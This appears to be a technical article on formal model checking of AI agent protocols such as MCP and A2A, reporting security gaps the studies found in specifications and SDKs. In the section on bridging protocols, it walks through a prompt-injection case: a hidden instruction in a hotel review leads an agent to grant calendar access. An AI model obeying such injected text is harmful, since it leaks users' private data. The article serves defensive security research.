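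Zheng and colleagues built AgentThread, which does this for agent protocols, and presented it in June 2026. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) described its forerunner in March. Both studies cover MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP and the Agent Client Protocol for code editors.

### From a requirement to a test

AgentThread uses TLA+, a language that describes a system as a starting state and a set of possible steps. In the A2A model, a state records which permissions each agent holds and which it has delegated. The security property becomes an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. A program called a model checker explores those states, up to a set limit, and tests the invariant in each. If the invariant fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that led to the failure.

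The process has five stages:

1. The researchers collect the specification, data formats, examples and SDK code. Where these conflict, the specification's rules take priority.
2. Software drafts a record of each requirement, with its strength (must, should, may or not specified), the party it binds and a link to its source. Automatic checks reject a record if its source passage isn't in the document.
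3. A compiler turns the accepted records into a TLA+ model. If a requirement has two plausible readings, the model allows both.
4. A model checker called TLC tests each invariant in a separate run, because it stops at the first violation it finds.
5. An adapter, a small program written for each SDK, turns the steps of the counterexample into calls to the real software. AgentThread tests the invariant again after each call.

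The model labels each step as permitted by the protocol, accidental (such as a token expiring) or an attacker's action. A counterexample therefore shows whether the failure requires an attacker. In MCP, for example, TLC found that a session could open and close normally and still leave its credential valid.

Some counterexamples come from a mistake in the model or an ambiguous sentence in the specification, and the researchers have separate labels for these. For the rest, they record whether the fault lies in the specification, the software or both.

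### The delegation property in full

The rule that delegation may only narrow authority becomes this invariant in AgentRFC:

for all agents *a* ≠ *b*: delegation[*a*][*b*] ⊆ original_caps[*a*]

Here delegation[*a*][*b*] is the set of permissions that *a* has passed to *b*, and original_caps[*a*] is the set that *a* held itself. Three agents are enough to break the rule. Suppose the traveller lets her travel agent search for rooms, book one and charge her card:

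| Step | What happens | Is the delegated set within what the delegator held? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The travel agent holds {search, book, charge}. The booking and payment agents hold no permissions from this traveller. | Nothing delegated yet |
| 1 | The travel agent delegates {book} to Harbour's booking agent. | Yes: {book} ⊆ {search, book, charge} |
| 2 | The booking agent, now under an attacker's control, delegates {book, charge} to the payment agent. | No: {book, charge} ⊄ {book} |

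AgentThread's counterexample for A2A has the same form. One agent delegates a permission, and an attacker then delegates it again, beyond what the recipient was allowed to pass on.

A2A doesn't prevent step 2 because it has no standard way to express a delegated permission. The payment agent receives the request to charge the card as an ordinary message. It can authenticate the booking agent, but it can't use the message to check what the travel agent granted. It may still refuse under its own policy, which A2A leaves to each operator.

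Zheng and colleagues call this a design gap because A2A's specification sets no limit on what an agent may delegate further. An SDK that allows step 2 therefore breaks no rule. Zheng and Zhang suggest raising such a finding with the protocol's maintainers as a feature request rather than a compliance bug.

The invariant doesn't quite match the narrowing rule. If `original_caps` means the permissions an agent held at the start, as its name suggests, then the booking agent would break the invariant by passing on exactly {book}, which the narrowing rule allows. The invariant can also be too lenient. If the booking agent has its own permission to read every guest's booking and passes that to the payment agent, the invariant still holds, although the traveller never granted this access. A better property would compare each delegation with the permissions granted for that task.

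The payment agent would need to see the grant to enforce such a property. AGNTCY has sketched a signed object that lists the task, the permitted actions and the resources they apply to, but its identity service doesn't issue them yet. An A2A request also doesn't name the skill it invokes, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the message. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's permissions, because otherwise a caller could give itself new ones.

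### Four classes of finding

Both studies classify each failed check by what the specification requires, so that readers can tell a breach from a missing feature:

| Class | What the specification contains | Example | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated | A MUST rule | MCP servers must sanitise tool outputs, but five hostile texts passed through the SDK unchanged | A breach of the specification |
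| Recommended | A SHOULD rule or similar advice | MCP advises limiting how long tokens last but doesn't require servers to revoke them when a session closes | A gap in recommended protection |
| Framework hardening | No requirement | A2A sets no limit on further delegation | A design gap |
| Layer completeness | A whole area left vague | AgentRFC found ANP's rules for closing a session vague | A structural gap |

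Only the first class shows that an implementation breaks its protocol, and even then it can be unclear who is responsible. MCP's sanitising rule applies to servers, so an SDK developer could argue that sanitising is the job of whoever builds a server with the SDK.

A single sentence in a specification can determine whether a security flaw counts as a violation or a design gap. Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* describes a proposal with four security points, only three of which reached the published text. The missing one would have required servers to check who was asking for a task, so a server without this check would have violated the proposal but has only a design gap under the published text. MCP's conformance suite lists the missing rule by name but excludes it because it cannot be tested from the messages alone.

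### What AgentThread found

AgentThread applied 11 checks to five protocols, which gives 55 combinations. It found 35 failures in the specifications, 10 passes and 10 combinations where the check didn't apply or the researchers didn't run it. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the 35 failures. The study ran 80 such tests, 13 of them on A2A's SDK. AgentRFC had reported 33 failures and 42 tests.

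The table gives A2A's results, with each check described as in AgentRFC:

| Check | What it requires | Result for A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Every message has a defined structure | Pass |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state, including errors | Pass |
| Identity binding | No action succeeds for an unauthenticated party | Pass |
| Capability attestation | Cryptography ties an agent's declared abilities to that agent | Pass |
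| Credential and registry integrity | Credentials end when the session does | Fails in specification and SDK |
| Delegation | Delegated permissions never grow | Fails in specification and SDK |
| Consent | The user explicitly approves sensitive operations | Fails in specification and SDK |
| Audit | Every operation leaves a record | Fails in specification and SDK |
| Fail-secure defaults | Errors lead to the most restrictive behaviour | Fails in specification |
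| Composition safety | Protections survive when protocols are combined | Fails in specification |
| Content integrity | Outside text cannot change an agent's controlling instructions | Not applicable or not checked |

A2A passed more checks than any other protocol, while MCP passed none. All four failures confirmed in A2A's SDK are design gaps rather than violations of A2A's rules. The last row matters because hostile text from a peer is one of the main dangers to an A2A client, and the A2A-only study doesn't assess it.

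Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for each control in four of the protocols. In 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification assigned the duty to someone but the SDK had no mechanism for it. Apart from basic message and session rules, only ANP's identity check had both an owner and working enforcement.

### When a bridge joins two protocols

Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) had already argued in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* that researchers miss coordination problems when they analyse MCP and A2A separately. AgentThread tests this by adding a bridge (a program that carries information from one protocol to the other) to its models.

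Suppose the travel company runs a coordinator that reads web pages through MCP and assigns work to other agents through A2A. The traveller has let the coordinator search, book and read her calendar, but the coordinator gives Harbour's agent permission only to book.

1. An MCP tool returns a hotel review containing a hidden instruction to share the traveller's calendar with the hotel.
2. The coordinator's model follows the instruction and gives Harbour's agent permission to read the calendar.
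3. Harbour's agent reads the calendar.

The MCP messages are well formed, and the coordinator has delegated only a permission it held, so the delegation rule is intact. The broken rule concerns both protocols at once. If a tool's output has influenced the bridge, no agent on the A2A side may end up with more than its original grant:

bridge_compromised ⇒ for every agent *a*: caps[*a*] ⊆ original_caps[*a*]

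AgentThread's model of MCP and A2A produced this kind of failure. The audit trail in the model was also incomplete, because neither protocol's records covered the bridge. In the hotel example, one log would show a review and the other a new permission, with nothing to connect them.

Across eight combined models, 30 of 43 security obligations had counterexamples. A2A appears in four of the models:

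| Combination | Obligations | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 |
| ACP and A2A | 5 | 3 |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 |
| Two A2A systems | 4 | 2 |
| The four combinations without A2A | 21 | 15 |

In the ANP combination, strong identity checks did nothing to limit what agents could delegate.

The rate of 30 failures in 43 depends on which obligations the researchers chose. Twelve are controls that check whether the bridge stays within its stated limits, and a sound bridge should pass them. If all 12 passed, 30 of the 31 obligations that test for attacks failed. AgentRFC reported failures in 20 of 21 in its five combined models. Zheng and Zhang stress that studying one protocol at a time could not reveal these failures, but this is partly true by definition, since the properties refer to both sides of a bridge.

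No one is responsible for the missing control because each party is responsible for only part of the path. MCP's maintainers can set rules for tool output and A2A's for tasks, but neither specification covers the program in between. SDK developers don't cover it either. The A2A Project's *Security Guide* for the .NET SDK leaves authentication, authorisation and the separation of customers to the application developer. Someone who finds the problem may have no maintainer to report it to, as with the two-server leak that Snyk Labs demonstrated.

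In practice, whoever runs the bridge is responsible. AgentThread's models can help because they list each bridge's rights, such as writing to an agent's context or changing permissions, and a counterexample shows which right made the failure possible. The travel company could let its coordinator pass reviews to other agents but have ordinary software, outside the coordinator's model, fix each agent's permissions before the coordinator reads any outside text.

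### How strong the evidence is

The models have to be small because the number of states grows very quickly with their size. The A2A model has at most four agents, three permissions, eight messages and 12 operations. Four agents form 12 ordered pairs, and each pair can have any of 2³ = 8 sets of delegated permissions, so there are 8¹² possible delegation tables, or about 69 billion. A fifth agent would raise this to 8²⁰, more than a billion billion.

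A counterexample found within these limits is also valid in a larger system. A pass is weaker evidence, because an attack might need a fifth agent or a thirteenth operation. One way to test a pass is to break the model deliberately and confirm that the checker reports a violation. OpenClaw's *formal verification*, which documents similar checks on another agent project, describes many models paired with deliberately broken versions. It also says that the checks don't prove the software secure, and that outsiders couldn't repeat them because the repository holding the models was unreachable.

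These state models mostly leave out language models. AgentThread assumes that hostile text can influence an agent, then works out what could follow. The calendar leak is therefore possible, but the study doesn't estimate how often a language model would follow the instructions in the review.

The researchers write the adapters by hand, which adds another layer of interpretation. AgentRFC's A2A adapter turned the model's steps, including "delegation" and "consent", into web requests. A2A has no operation with either name, so the researchers had to decide which request counted as a delegation. A poor choice could hide a real failure or produce one that real agents would avoid.

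Some evidence also comes from reading source code instead of running it. If AgentThread finds no field or function for consent in an SDK, it can record the control as absent. This is reasonable evidence about the SDK but weaker about a deployed agent, because Harbour could ask the traveller for approval in its own application without changing the SDK's code. The study tested no running A2A server beyond the SDK, and the failures it reports involving a bridge to A2A come only from models.

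The researchers also chose the properties. Someone who thinks a messaging protocol should leave consent and delegation to applications could accept every A2A result and still find no fault in the protocol. The four classes show this disagreement but don't settle it. Operators can still use the findings, because they have to supply these controls themselves either way.

The results also depend on which documents the researchers read. AgentRFC calls ANP the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and treats it as the least mature of the five protocols, while AgentThread calls it the Agent Network Protocol and says it has the strongest built-in security. The two studies may therefore have examined different documents. AgentThread's tables are also inconsistent about whether tests confirmed some failures in ANP and the Agent Client Protocol, but they are consistent about A2A.

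### What version 1.0 could change

AgentThread tested version 0.3.25 of the A2A SDK. It isn't clear which version of the specification it modelled, because it dates its copy of the A2A documents only to March 2026, the month version 1.0 was frozen. The table compares A2A's six failures with the text of version 1.0. The last column is inferred from that text, not tested.

| Failure | What version 1.0 provides | Likely effect |
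|---|---|---|
| Delegation | No limit on further delegation | Remains a design gap |
| Consent | A way to pause for approval, but no general duty to use it | Probably remains |
| Audit | Advice to log security events and keep audit trails for sensitive operations | Moves to the recommended class |
| Credentials | Advice to support revocation | Moves to the recommended class |
| Fail-secure defaults | A missing version header still means 0.3 | Probably remains |
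| Composition safety | No security rules for a bridge to another protocol | Remains |

Before version 1.0, the A2A specification already had an `auth-required` state that paused a task to obtain extra credentials. The 1.0 specification also covers human approval before a destructive action. But according to a later working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, A2A doesn't define the "scope, representation, validity, or revocation semantics" of the approval that comes back. A checker would therefore still have no standard limits to compare with the agent's next action.

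Checking servers against version 1.0 could also produce new findings. This version requires servers to check authorisation on every operation, so a server that shows a task to a traveller its own policy excludes would now breach a MUST rule.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the A2A tests on a 1.0 SDK. The old results still matter to operators who run 0.3. They may also matter to those who turn on the compatibility mode in newer SDKs, although that mode may behave differently from 0.3.25.

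The closest later study, *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers only MCP. It compared the limits in MCP's published data format with those its SDKs enforce, and used a language model to look for missing behavioural rules. It confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK, although all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite passed. In one case, the Python SDK accepted 1,001 for a setting that must lie between 0 and 1. All 32 public servers tested accepted two kinds of malformed web address. Many of these gaps may be harmless on their own, but they show that passing the conformance suite can leave many gaps undetected, even in widely used SDKs.

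### Card authenticity, version choice and revocation

AgentThread's checks cover card authenticity only in part. In March, AgentRFC reported that no protocol cryptographically tied an agent's declared abilities to the agent. By June, AgentThread had given A2A a pass on the same property. Card signatures are optional in A2A, so the pass probably means a mechanism exists, but it doesn't show that a client would reject a forged card. Developers can now test whether a client does so more easily because the Python and JavaScript SDKs include functions for verifying cards, as Ghumare describes. The Python version raises different errors for a missing signature and an invalid one.

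None of the 11 checks covers the choice of protocol version. A version floor would be easy to write as an invariant:

for every open session *s*: version[*s*] ≥ floor[peer(*s*)]

The model would need to include an attacker who can edit an unsigned card and a client that accepts whatever version is still listed on it. A model checker should then find the downgrade in a few steps. A tester would replay it by serving the edited card to a real client.

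AgentRFC covers revocation only for credentials. Its invariant requires a credential to be revoked in any state where its session has closed. It doesn't check whether a registry has removed an agent, or whether clients have learned of the removal. It also doesn't model time, so it can't distinguish a client that learns of a revocation in five minutes from one that takes a day. A model of registry revocation would need to include the time of the last refresh in each client's state, and have an invariant that no client accepts an agent for longer than a stated period after its removal.
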